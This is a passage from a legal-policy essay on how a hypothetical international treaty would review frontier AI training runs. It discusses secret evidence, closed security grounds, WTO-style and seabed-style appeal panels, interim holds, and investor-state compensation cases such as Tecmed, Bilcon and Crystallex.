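| Confidential annex | The panel, and perhaps a few of State A's lawyers | Judges who have read the evidence | State B won't show its sources to the government they spy on |
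| Security-cleared advocate | The panel and an advocate for State A's developer | Somebody who can question the evidence | The advocate can't discuss it with the developer |
| Neutral experts | A few engineers whom both states accept | An independent check of the facts | Engineers can't check a claim about intentions |

Britain introduced security-cleared advocates in 1997 for deportation cases. The advocate reads the secret file and argues for the person concerned, but normally may not speak to them about the case afterwards. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that such an advocate helps only if the person already knows enough to give useful instructions. The British government had accused two detainees of raising money for terrorists. It disclosed evidence about the money but kept secret the evidence linking it to terrorism, so the detainees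 could not challenge that link, and the Court ruled in their favour. In a training dispute, the two states would also have to settle who clears the advocate. State B will not trust a citizen of State A, so the advocate would have to come from a third country that neither side suspects.

The best method depends on what State B claims to know. Suppose its source reports that a criminal gang has an administrator's password for State A's data centre. Without meeting the source, the panel can tell the developer that somebody has stolen a password. The developer can replace every password by the evening, and neutral engineers can confirm the change. This resolves State B's objection and protects its source. UN inspectors in Iraq used intelligence in this way before the 2003 invasion, when they visited sites that Western agencies had suggested and found no weapons of mass destruction.

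Now say that State B has intercepted an order from State A's defence minister to use the model against State B's power grid. No inspection of the data centre can confirm that. The panel could read the intercept, but State B could have forged or misread it, and State A can't comment on a document it hasn't seen. The panel also has to allow for the fact that State B gains from being believed. Suppose it would otherwise put the chance of such a plan at 5 per cent. State B would report a real plan 90 per cent of the time and, because it gains either way, would claim to have found one 60 per cent of the time when there was none. Its word alone then raises the probability to:

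(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 7.3%

If the same report came from a neutral state that made false claims only 5 per cent of the time, the probability would rise to 49 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a panel should give little weight to a rival's unsupported claim and might ask whether any third country's intelligence service had seen the same thing.

There is a serious objection to treating State B's claim the way the Court treated the allegations against Kadi. Disregarding a true warning about a training run could do much more damage than mistakenly returning one rich man's money, and Scher and colleagues would presumably want the run stopped even at 7 per cent. A short, automatic hold would partly answer this objection. State B could delay the start of a run for 14 days by giving the panel a sealed statement of its evidence, and the hold would lapse unless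 the panel extended it. At the rental price assumed earlier for 100,000 chips, 14 days would cost the developer at most $67 million. Because a bluff could be that expensive for the developer, each state should get one hold per application and lose the right for a year if the panel finds that it had no real evidence.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies' secrets are easier to protect than governments' secrets, because courts and tribunals routinely handle them. Even the panel on Russia's transit restrictions adopted special rules for confidential business information. If State A's developer claims that the body treated a developer in State C better, a panel hearing the claim can read both files and show the relevant pages to outside lawyers, on condition that those lawyers do not work for any AI company for some years.

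Some checks might not require disclosure. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) include "proof-based" methods among three ways the two countries could check each other's claims about AI, but caution that the methods they discuss vary in maturity. Cryptographers can already prove some statements about a computation without revealing its contents. In principle, a developer could prove that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit without disclosing its code.

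Dangerous technical detail causes a different problem, because the person who most needs to know it may also be able to misuse it. For example, State B's engineers might discover that a model of network switch lets an intruder copy files unseen. If they explain this to State A's developer, State A's spies may learn how to break into every data centre that uses the switch, including State B's. The body can instead tell the developer to replace the switches without describing the flaw, have neutral engineers confirm that the flaw exists, and require State B's own developers to replace their switches too. If they are still using the switches a month later, the flaw was probably not the reason for the refusal.

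### A closed list of security grounds

Instead of a general exception, the treaty could list the security grounds on which the body may refuse a run and rule out all others. The list might contain four:

- Thieves with a stated level of skill and money could copy the model.
- The developer could not reliably stop the run or keep the model inside the data centre.
- The finished model would probably give its users serious help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
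- State A will not give inspectors the access they need to check the other three.

Each ground describes the run or the access to it, not the relationship between States A and B. A naval crisis would therefore make no difference, and State B's fear of falling behind, however sincere, would not be a ground. A panel could also ask for evidence on each ground and compare it with the evidence on State B's own runs.

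A closed list restricts reviewers only as much as its loosest item, so the wording needs care. Article XXI(b) is also a closed list, but its second heading covers goods that "indirectly" supply a military establishment, and armies can use almost any frontier model. An item on cyberattacks would be just as loose, because a model that finds software flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker. State B could therefore cite that item against any model that programs well.

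A list written today will also miss dangers nobody has thought of yet. The treaty could let a large majority of members add a ground to the list, for future applications only. It could also let the panel extend a 14-day hold if satisfied that an unlisted danger was new and grave. Giving the panel some discretion is a risk, but State B would have to convince neutral people rather than just invoke a clause.

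State B may reply that the list leaves out its greatest fear, a model that could find its submarines or disable its missiles. It should then propose a limit on military training runs that also binds its own army. If it can't get one and still feels threatened, it can leave the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the member must describe those events in its notice. Because withdrawal means giving up the whole treaty, a state would be less likely to use it than an exception just to hold up one company for six months.

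## Appeal to an independent panel

A closed list of grounds protects State A's developer only if someone outside the approving body can decide whether a refusal fits the list. The treaty must therefore specify who may appeal, who hears the appeal and how quickly, how closely they review the decision, and what they may order. The MIRI draft gives the task of resolving these disputes to the two governments most likely to be in conflict with each other.

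### Article XI of the MIRI draft

Suppose a Chinese inspector refuses to approve an American company's training run. Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues gives the company no right to complain, so it has to persuade the US government to complain instead. The United States notifies China, the Director-General and the Executive Council. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify its position. If that doesn't settle the matter, the United States can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council can have the Technical Body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution, but the Council has no deadline.

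Since the Council acts by consensus, it can rule against China only if China agrees. China might also be right on the law, because Article IV lets either country's inspector withhold approval.

If the Council did find a violation, it could order more monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the cyber and military measures in Article XII. These measures suit a state that trains too much AI. The Council could reprimand a state that wrongly blocked somebody else's run, but none of these measures would get the run approved. An Indian company would be even worse off, because the two governments whose inspectors had refused approval would judge India's complaint.

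Scher and colleagues wrote Article XI for a different purpose, which was to produce a ruling quickly enough that governments would wait for it before attacking each other's data centres. Bringing the two strongest governments together makes sense for that purpose. They based the article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for an answer. That convention also encourages members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate, an option that Article XI leaves out.

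*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety protocol that would separate these jobs. A council would take the main political decisions, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudication mechanism would settle disputes. State A needs at least that much separation and the speed of Article XI, and older courts rarely offer both.

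### The WTO's timetable

Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, as under the MIRI draft. A company has to convince its trade ministry to bring one, and the ministry may prefer to save its diplomatic goodwill for other issues. The complaining government must first hold talks with the other side, then ask for a panel, normally of three people. Either side may appeal the panel's report, but only on points of law.

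The rules set a time limit for each step and a faster track for urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods.

| Step | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before the complainant can ask for a panel | 60 days | 20 days |
| Choosing the panel, if the parties disagree | About 30 days | About 30 days |
| The panel's work | 6 months | 3 months |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most | 60 days, or 90 at most |
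| Total, with a 60-day appeal | About 330 days | About 200 days |

So even if everyone met the urgent deadlines, State A's six-month lead would be gone before the ruling. Holding 100,000 chips idle for 200 days would cost up to $960 million at the rental price assumed earlier. The table also leaves out the gaps between meetings. A government can block a complainant's first request for a panel, as the United States did on November 24, 2026, when Brazil wanted to challenge new American duties. The complainant then has to ask again at a later meeting, where only a consensus of all members can stop the panel. A losing government may also get a "reasonable period" to comply, with a guideline of up to 15 months.

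Trade cases are slow partly because the parties have to find panellists, agree on a timetable and write long submissions about markets and laws. An appeal over a training run would begin with a complete file and, if the body had a duty to give reasons, a letter stating the disputed points. A prepared tribunal can also rule quickly. During the Olympics, the Court of Arbitration for Sport keeps arbitrators on call and normally rules within 24 hours of receiving a case. Deciding whether a data centre is secure is usually harder than deciding whether a sprinter may run, but ten days seems possible for a standing panel with engineers on call.

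### How closely the panel looks

In law, the standard of review is how closely an appeal body examines the original decision. A panel may hear the whole application again and decide for itself, accept almost anything the first reviewers decided, or do something in between.

Article 11 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules requires panels to make "an objective assessment of the matter before it", including the facts. *DSU Article 11 and Appellate Review* (2020) points out that this wording comes from an older understanding among trading nations, negotiated during the Tokyo Round. The wording gives little guidance on reviewing a scientific regulator. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body placed the standard somewhere between a full rehearing and total deference. Ten years later, in *US – Continued Suspension*, it gave more helpful guidance. It held that a panel reviewing a risk assessment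 should ask whether respectable scientific opinion supports it, whether the reasoning is coherent, and whether the results justify the measure, rather than decide whether the assessment is correct.

In State A's case, a panel applying this test would reject the letter that called the containment evidence insufficient without saying why, because it would have no reasoning to assess. It would probably uphold the detailed letter. It could check the letter's calculation of how long a theft would take, but would not ask whether checking the logs every 20 days might work as well as every 14. The panel could also review the rule that every large run needs a data centre inside a mountain. It would ask for evidence that a well-guarded ordinary building was inadequate, and the claim that rock is harder to break into would be a weak justification.

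A stricter review would catch more pretexts, but three people with ten days would be overruling engineers who had spent two months on the file, and they would sometimes approve a dangerous run by mistake. Every refused developer would also appeal, because it would have nothing to lose. A very deferential review would miss pretexts, because State B's reviewer would need only one respectable engineer who shares the objection, and in a field as unsettled as AI safety there will usually be one.

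The treaty can set different standards of review for different questions. The panel could decide for itself whether the body met its deadlines, excluded conflicted reviewers, used a permitted ground and treated State C's developer in the same way, because none of these questions requires a forecast. It could apply the *Continued Suspension* test to forecasts, such as how likely a thief is to succeed or what the finished model will be able to do. Security claims based on secret evidence need the separate procedure already described.

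The WTO's experience shows the risk of leaving these boundaries vague. Appeals are supposed to cover only law, but Article 11 legally requires panels to assess the facts objectively, so a government that disliked a panel's factual findings could argue that the panel had breached this duty. *DSU Article 11 and Appellate Review* describes this as a way to bring issues involving facts before the Appellate Body. In February 2020, the USTR complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its authority by reviewing panels' findings of fact, including findings about the meaning of a member's own laws. This was one of several grievances that led the United States to stop the Appellate Body from working.

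### Winning too late

A WTO panel that finds a breach recommends that the losing government bring its measure into line with the rules. It may suggest how. If the government doesn't comply in time, it can offer compensation, or the winner can ask permission to suspend some of its own obligations, usually by raising tariffs. These remedies look forward. They aim to end the breach and ordinarily do nothing about losses the winner has already suffered. (Whether State A's developer should be able to claim damages is a separate question.)

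Ending the breach can take many years. In July 2026, almost 20 years after the panel's report in *EC–Biotech*, the EU (2026) was still giving WTO members status reports on the case, listing newly authorised types of soybean and maize. It also continued to insist that the ruling does not cover its approval system.

A late remedy still helps exporters harmed by a tariff or a slow crop regulator, because they can sell next year's harvest, but it helps State A's developer much less. If State B's bloc withdrew its objection after 15 months, it would have complied with the ruling and still kept everything it gained by objecting.

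Retaliation is an even worse fit. State A would most naturally suspend an obligation by voting against State B's next training run, which would turn a safety review into a way to get redress. State C, which is friendly with everybody and has no important reviewers, couldn't retaliate even in this way.

### A court without judges

The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's economy ministry (METI), reports that the judges' terms began to run out in June 2017, that only one judge remained in December 2019, and that the last judge's term ended a year later. The vacancies went unfilled because WTO members appoint judges by consensus, so any member at the meeting can block an appointment by objecting, and the United States objected each time.

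WTO members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to the Appellate Body stays pending indefinitely because the body has no judges. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The United States did this after a panel ruled on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, according to St. James in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. By April 2025 governments had appealed 32 panel rulings into the void. The encyclopaedia article *Appellate Body* cites this WTO count and adds that 11 were in cases against the United States and two in cases it had brought. The other 19 were in cases between other governments, some of which say they want the Appellate Body restored.

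On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States rejected it, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint is serious even for those who dislike the refusal to fill vacancies. A government that accepts a panel's authority over training runs will also want some protection against the panel extending its own powers.

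The WTO's lower panels have kept working because no government can block one by withholding its consent. If the two sides can't agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them. A training treaty could apply the same rule to its permanent panel. If members had not filled a vacancy after 30 days, an outside official, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, would fill it. Sitting members would also stay on until their successors arrived. The panel's ruling should be final, because a second appeal would add weeks and give the loser a way to avoid the ruling. In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final, though only at an information session.

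### The interim arrangement

In 2020, some WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under an existing WTO rule that allows governments to settle disputes by arbitration. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, Japan, Britain and the EU belong to it. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a statement that the participants' ministers issued in March, does not list the United States among them.

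The WTO's interim appeal arrangement has a short but respectable record. Its arbitrators issued their first award on December 21, 2022, in an EU complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries. Pauwelyn (2023) used that case to explain the new procedure in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*. In July 2025, the arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute with China about court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. China has thus already agreed to let neutral arbitrators make the final decision on its treatment of foreign technology companies, though the stakes were patent royalties rather than leadership in AI.

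The arrangement draws its arbitrators at random from a pool of ten, which protects the parties even if some arbitrators are biased. Suppose three arbitrators sit on each case, two votes decide it, and two of the ten would always side with State B. Of the 120 possible panels, 64 (53 per cent) would include at least one of those two, but only eight (7 per cent) would include both and so give State B control of the result. Because nobody knows beforehand which three will sit, anyone hoping to bribe a panel would also have to bribe most of the pool.

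But a voluntary appeal court binds only the countries that join it. *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, a study of panel reports from 2020 to 2022, notes that a dispute between a participant and a non-participant can still be appealed into the void. This includes any dispute between the United States and China. Pelc's *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* treats the arrangement as a test of whether institutions can work around a member that blocks them. Trade institutions can do this to some extent, because countries like Japan and Brazil still gain from settling disputes with each other. A training treaty that worked around the United States or China would leave out about half of the AI training it was meant to govern.

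In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and conclude that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals.

### Two keys for the deep sea

Mining the floor of the open ocean already requires two approvals. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a state to sponsor it and take responsibility for supervising it, and the International Seabed Authority to approve its plan of work. The sponsor corresponds to the national key and the Authority to the international key. By 2025 the Authority had about 30 exploration contracts in force and had not yet licensed any commercial mining.

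The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, examines the plan first and makes a recommendation to the Council, which has 36 member states. A 1994 agreement changed the voting rules, largely to satisfy industrialised countries that feared the majority would block their companies. The agreement divides most of the Council into four chambers. Large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters each have a chamber of four states, and developing countries have the other chamber.

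The two-thirds majority needed to reject a plan that the Commission has recommended must include a majority in every chamber. Two states in a chamber of four could therefore save a recommended plan even if the other 34 wanted to reject it. If the Council takes no decision within 60 days, the plan is approved, unless the Council has set a longer period. If the Commission doesn't recommend the plan, the Council can still approve it, but only by a two-thirds majority, and three states in a chamber of four can block it.

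The Commission is the weak point for State A, because governments nominate its members and the Council elects them. Requiring two-thirds approval for each expert, or drawing experts at random as is done with the trade arbitrators, would make it harder for State B to secure a favourable decision in advance by influencing who is chosen.

The convention also offers a rejected applicant more than WTO law does. Article 152 forbids the Authority to discriminate, except for special consideration for developing countries where the convention provides for it. Under Article 187, a sponsored company that is refused a contract can bring its own case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, made up of 11 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The sponsoring state can take part, and can sue in its own name if it thinks the Authority has misused its power. A training treaty should copy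 these provisions. State A's developer could then appeal even if State A's foreign ministry wanted to avoid a dispute with State B, and State A could still end the matter by withdrawing its own approval.

Under Article 189, the judges have no jurisdiction over how the Authority exercises its discretion, and they may "in no case" substitute their own. They also can't strike down its general regulations. They can decide whether applying a regulation to a particular company would breach the Authority's obligations, and whether the Authority has exceeded or misused its powers.

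Under such a rule, State A's developer could win by showing that the body had approved State C's identical log interval, but not by showing that the reviewers were wrong about the danger of theft. The mountain rule would remain in force whatever the judges decided, although they could stop the body from applying it to this developer if that would be discriminatory. I think Article 189 favours the Authority too much to suit training runs, where a badly reasoned forecast is the most likely form of abuse, and that the *Continued Suspension* test would fix most of that problem.

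The Chamber decided no case of politically motivated refusal in its first 25 years, so nobody knows how well it would handle one. Its main contribution has been a 2011 advisory opinion, which held that rich and poor sponsoring states generally have the same duties, since companies might otherwise look for "sponsoring States of convenience" with lax supervision. AI developers could do the same if the national key belonged to whichever country they chose to register in. Tying the key to the location of the chips would make that harder.

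The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under American law alone.

Delay also does less harm to a seabed mining company than to an AI developer. The metal will usually still be there if the company wins after five years, but a developer's planned model may be obsolete after one.

### What the panel may order

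If State A's developer wins its appeal, the panel will usually order a remand, which sends the decision back to the reviewing body to decide again without the mistake. Remand suits a body that gave poor reasons or missed an annex, because the engineers who know the file can correct the error in days. It also leaves the safety judgement to people who are qualified to make it. But State B's reviewer may issue the same refusal with better-written reasons, much as the American securities regulator did in the *Chenery* litigation. The panel should therefore list the points that remain open, treat the rest as settled, and set a deadline for the new decision.

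If the panel found bias, it would make little sense to return the file to the biased reviewer. New reviewers would avoid that problem, but they would have to read everything from the beginning, and there may be few qualified people left to ask. If they need 20 days instead of ten, the developer may pay another $48 million for its idle chips. The panel could instead replace only the biased reviewer and keep the others, unless they had plainly followed that reviewer's lead.

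Conditional approval works best for a narrow defect. For example, the panel could approve the run on the condition that the developer reviews its logs every 14 days and neutral engineers confirm that it does. Tired judges working late might invent a safety measure that nobody has tried. They should choose only among conditions that the body, the developer or the panel's own engineers have tested, and remand the case if it needs anything more ambitious.

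Outright approval is the strongest order and the hardest to justify, because nobody responsible for safety will have agreed to the run. A narrow power in English law could serve as a model. A judge who quashes a decision of a lower court or tribunal for an error of law may substitute a new decision if only one was possible without the error. The panel could likewise approve a run if the body's own engineers had found every standard met and the only objection was one the treaty excludes, such as State A's growing strength. It might also approve a run after a second defective refusal, if the panel's own engineers had found no danger. Without a last resort like this, State B could keep blocking the run even after losing every appeal.

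I expect remand to be the right order in most cases. If the developer had three days to appeal, the panel ten to rule and the body ten to decide again, the process would take 23 days and cost at most $110 million in computing time, about a quarter of the cost of a 90-day delay.

### Starting the run before the ruling

To avoid waiting, the developer could ask for interim relief, a temporary order that applies until the panel rules. Here, the order would let training begin. Courts often grant such orders when waiting would do more damage than an order that turns out to be mistaken. The law of the sea allows them to protect the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and leaves judges to decide what to do when the two conflict.

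For a training run, the conflict is very lopsided. Say that waiting costs the developer $400 million, roughly the full price of a 90-day delay. If the danger is real and the run starts, assume the harm comes to $1 trillion, which is less than the Covid-19 pandemic cost the world. Let p be the chance that the danger is real. Starting at once has an expected cost of p × $1 trillion. Waiting wastes $400 million if the danger turns out not to be real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × $400 million. Starting is the better choice only if:

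p < $0.4 billion / ($1,000 billion + $0.4 billion) ≈ 0.04%

That is about one chance in 2,500. No engineer could honestly promise a figure that low for a new kind of model, so the panel should nearly always keep the run on hold. Scher and colleagues would say that no figure is low enough.

State A might object that the calculation leaves out the value of its lead. If State A values that lead at $10 billion, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent. But State B gains much of what State A loses by waiting, so a panel that serves all the members can't count the full $10 billion as a loss.

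Because the hold is almost automatic, protecting the developer means keeping it short. Each day of the hold costs up to $4.8 million, whether or not the objection has merit, so a fast remand is worth more to State A than a generous remedy at the end of a long case.

Under the same arithmetic, State B gains by inventing dangers. Suppose the panel knows from experience that 99 of every 100 objections from State B are false. The 1 per cent chance that a new one is true is still 25 times the threshold, so the panel has to hold the run. State B can also lower the threshold, without penalty, by exaggerating the possible harm. If it claims a harm of $10 trillion, the threshold falls to one chance in 25,000.

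Correcting a flaw in the calculation eases this problem. The calculation assumes that waiting removes the danger, which is true only if the panel or its engineers would find it during the appeal. If they would learn nothing, for instance because no test could reveal the danger, the run would start anyway after the appeal, with the same risk and at greater cost. If they have a one in ten chance of finding a real danger, waiting prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, and the threshold rises tenfold, to about 0.4 per cent.

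Before it grants or extends a hold, the panel should require State B to say what someone could check, and how soon. If State B objects that an administrator can copy the model through a particular port, it easily meets this requirement, because an engineer can inspect the port the next day. An objection that the model may develop unforeseen abilities should not justify a hold, since ten more days would not resolve it and it would apply equally to State B's own developer. It might be a reason to refuse large runs in general, if the treaty allows that.

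The panel may sometimes be able to let a run proceed to a fixed amount of computation and stop there until the ruling, because a model trained from scratch is weak for the first days. Suppose the chance of a real flaw is 0.1 per cent, and 1 per cent of the possible harm would come from the first ten days. The expected harm in that time is $10 million, while leaving the chips idle would cost $48 million, so starting makes sense. If the chance of a flaw is 1 per cent, the expected harm is $100 million, so waiting is better. A partial start is also unsuitable when a developer is improving a model that is already powerful, since a thief could do damage with it on the first day.

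State B may also want to appeal, against an approval. If an appeal automatically suspended the decision, as it does for the ICAO Council's rulings on disputes, this right would be State B's best means of delay. State B would appeal against every approval, and the panel's calculations would favor holding every run. The treaty could avoid most of the delay by fixing the date of the appeal in advance. If the body had to decide 30 days before the developer's chips were due, the panel could hear State B's objections before the chips arrived.

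## Compensation claims by developers

State A's developer could win its appeal in 23 days and still have spent up to $110 million on idle chips. An order to reconsider the refusal would not recover any of that money. In other industries, a foreign company that loses money because a government refused it a permit for bad reasons can often sue that government, and one such company won more than a billion dollars.

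### How a company sues a state

More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force, most of them between two countries. Each country promises to treat the other's investors fairly, and most of the treaties let investors enforce that promise through investor-state arbitration. The company sues the state directly, whereas at the WTO its own government would have to take up the case. The tribunal usually has three arbitrators. Typically each side chooses one, and the parties or those two arbitrators agree on a president.

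When a company wins, the tribunal nearly always awards money. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), a former agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, a tribunal could order damages or the return of property but could not make a government issue a permit. If the losing state doesn't pay, the company can ask courts in other countries to seize the state's commercial property.

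Investors rely most on the promise of fair and equitable treatment, which bars a state from treating a foreign investor arbitrarily or in bad faith. Treaties seldom explain it further. Some, including NAFTA, tie it to a minimum standard in customary international law, which only serious misconduct breaches. Some tribunals have read it more generously. *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003), an award published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, contains the most generous well-known reading. The tribunal held that an investor may expect a state to act consistently, without ambiguity and "totally transparently", and to use its legal powers for their usual purpose. A state can breach this standard without acting in bad faith.

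The lawyer Zachary Douglas objected that this standard describes perfect regulation in a perfect world and that few governments could meet it. But the part about legal powers would suit State A's developer, because a reviewer who uses a safety power to protect State B's lead is using it for a purpose other than safety.

### Tecmed: the landfill outside Hermosillo

In 1996 Tecmed, a Spanish waste company, bought a hazardous-waste landfill near the Mexican city of Hermosillo at a public auction. Residents objected, especially after trucks began bringing in contaminated soil from another state. Protesters blocked the entrance for over a month and held a sit-in at the town hall for 192 days. Tecmed agreed to move once the authorities had found a new site. In November 1998, before they had found one, the federal environment agency refused to renew the landfill's annual permit and ordered it to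 close.

The agency gave technical reasons. Tecmed had overfilled one part of the site and accepted types of waste that its permit did not cover. These breaches were real, but the environmental enforcement office had found no danger to public health and imposed modest fines. The authorities were also willing to let Tecmed run a larger landfill elsewhere, which suggests they did not consider it careless.

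A month before the refusal, the agency more or less admitted the real reason when it wrote to the company that there were "political issues that have to be taken into account". The official who signed both documents, Cristina Cortinas de Nava, testified that she had consulted the city and the state government, and that the refusal was partly meant to pressure the company to relocate. The tribunal concluded that the refusal did not fully reflect the agency's reasons. It also criticised the agency for raising the breaches only six days before the permit expired, when the company could no longer fix them.

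Tecmed won although the tribunal found no evidence that Mexico had discriminated against it for being Spanish. The agency would presumably have closed a Mexican company's landfill on the same site. The fair and equitable treatment standard therefore covers more than politically motivated denial of training runs, which has to be based on nationality or rivalry. State A's developer could win by showing that the stated reason was not the real one, without proving that State B's ambition was the motive.

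The developer might not find evidence as good as Tecmed's. The agency sent its letter to Tecmed, and the letter's author answered questions at the hearing. State B's reviewer would probably avoid doing either.

### Bilcon: a criterion nobody had announced

The American company Bilcon and its owners, the Clayton family, wanted to open a quarry and shipping terminal on the coast of Nova Scotia, and provincial officials encouraged them. The Canadian and Nova Scotian governments then appointed a joint panel to assess the project's environmental effects. In 2007 the panel recommended rejecting the project because the quarry would conflict with "community core values", and both governments followed its advice, according to IISD's *UNCITRAL tribunal finds Canada's environmental assessment breached international minimum standard of treatment* (2015).

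According to the law professor Bankes (2015), the company argued that the panel had deliberately failed to identify measures that would reduce the harm. It won in 2015, by two votes to one, because of the panel's conduct. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Damages* (2019) restates the majority's two main findings. The panel had relied on an unprecedented criterion without giving Bilcon fair notice of it. It had also failed to assess, as Canadian law required, which serious effects would remain after the developer took measures to reduce them.

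Bilcon had no admission to rely on, so its best evidence came from other applicants' files. The tribunal read the reports on similar projects and found that every other panel had done the analysis that Bilcon's panel had left out. The majority also held that Canada had treated Bilcon less favourably than its own investors in like circumstances. A developer in State A could use the same method if it could obtain the body's other decisions.

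The dissenting arbitrator thought the majority had misread the report (*Dissenting Opinion of Professor Donald McRae*). He thought "core values" was just a name for effects on fishing, tourism and daily life, which the panel had to consider and Bilcon had failed to address. He added that a breach of Canadian law is not automatically a breach of the treaty. The Government of Canada (2015) told another tribunal two months later that the award contained "fundamental errors". It also asked a Canadian court to set the award aside, and lost in 2018.

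McRae's objection would come up again if the body refused a run because the developer lacked a "responsible safety culture". That phrase might be an invented criterion or a reasonable summary of six published standards that the developer had failed. The body could show which it was by linking each finding in its decision letter to a numbered standard.

Although Bilcon won on liability, the tribunal awarded it only $7 million plus interest in 2019. The company had sought $443 million, according to iNFOnews, mostly for 50 years of lost profits. To recover those profits, Bilcon had to show that a fair review would "in all probability" have led to approval. The tribunal thought approval was a realistic possibility but not certain enough. A fair panel could have rejected the quarry to protect right whales and lobsters, or imposed conditions that made it unprofitable, and ministers could have overruled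 a favourable panel. Bilcon had therefore lost only the chance of a fair review. The tribunal valued that chance mainly by what the Claytons had spent on the project, but also considered earlier deals over the site, including Bilcon's 2004 purchase of its former partner's stake.

### Crystallex: the permit that was ready to collect

Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, had a contract to develop Las Cristinas, a large gold deposit in Venezuela. In May 2007 the environment ministry told it in writing that it could have its permit once it posted a bond and paid some fees, according to the federal district court in Washington's 2017 opinion on the award. Crystallex paid, but in April 2008 the ministry refused the permit, citing damage to the environment and to indigenous peoples in the surrounding forest reserve.

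President Hugo Chávez and other senior officials said publicly between 2008 and 2010 that Venezuela intended to nationalise its gold, and a state company cancelled Crystallex's mining contract in 2011, according to IISD's *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2016). The tribunal saw the refusal and the cancellation as parts of a political plan to take the mine without paying for it, and ordered Venezuela to pay $1.202 billion plus interest. Crystallex's announcement quotes the tribunal as calling the ministry's conduct "arbitrary" and "non-transparent and inconsistent".

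Many of the public statements came after the refusal, so on their own they might only show what the government decided later. The ministry's change of position is better evidence. By promising the permit in return for a bond and fees, the ministry implied that it had no remaining environmental objections, and it would have needed a new fact to justify raising one later. A training body that told State A's developer that its file met every standard, and then refused the run, would be in much the same position.

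Venezuela did not pay voluntarily, so Crystallex spent years in American courts trying to force the sale of shares in the parent company of Citgo, an oil refiner owned by Venezuela's state oil company.

### Philip Morris loses to Uruguay

A company can also lose badly, as Philip Morris did against Uruguay. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of each cigarette packet, up from 50, and allowed only one version of each brand, so that smokers would not think "light" or "gold" cigarettes were safer. Philip Morris had to withdraw several products and sued for about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. In July 2016 the tribunal dismissed all its claims and ordered it to contribute $7 million to Uruguay's legal costs. IISD's *Investment Law and Sustainable Development* lists the case under "Right to Regulate".

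The tribunal held that it should defer to governments on public health. Uruguay did not have to carry out its own research or prove that each rule would reduce smoking. It could rely on an international tobacco treaty and the evidence behind it, and the World Health Organization supported both rules. The rules applied to every manufacturer, and the government clearly wanted people to smoke less.

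One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented on the single-version rule, which he considered arbitrary because no other country had adopted it and Uruguay had kept little record of any discussion before doing so. The majority accepted the thin record. A training body that applied an untested containment rule to every developer would probably win too, even if some engineers thought the rule unnecessary. But the majority's view would be less reassuring if the rule stopped only State A's developer, because a thin record would leave the panel with no recorded reasons to weigh against the alleged political motive.

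### The wrong country and the wrong defendant

Existing treaties would not help State A's developer much against State B, because they protect investments that a foreigner has made in the country it is suing, and the developer's data centre is in State A. The treaty in Tecmed's case, for example, required each state to treat fairly the investments that the other state's investors made "in its territory".

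Tribunals have rejected claims from companies in a similar position. In 2007 a group of Texan farmers and irrigation districts lost a NAFTA claim against Mexico, which they accused of keeping water that should have reached them down the Rio Grande. Their farms were in Texas, so they were not investors in Mexico. A year later, Canadian cattle ranchers lost a claim over the closure of the American border to their animals after a case of mad cow disease in Canada. Their ranches were in Canada, so they were not investors in the United States.

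State A's developer could open an office in State B and claim it as an investment. The developer would have to show that the refusal had damaged the office, and the tribunal might compensate only for that damage. A foreign shareholder in the developer might sue State A for withholding the national key, but this would not help if State A had approved the run and the international body had blocked it.

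Suing the international body is harder still, because treaties and national laws usually make such bodies immune from suit. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the UN was immune, even though it had not offered the victims another way to settle their claims, which its convention on immunity requires.

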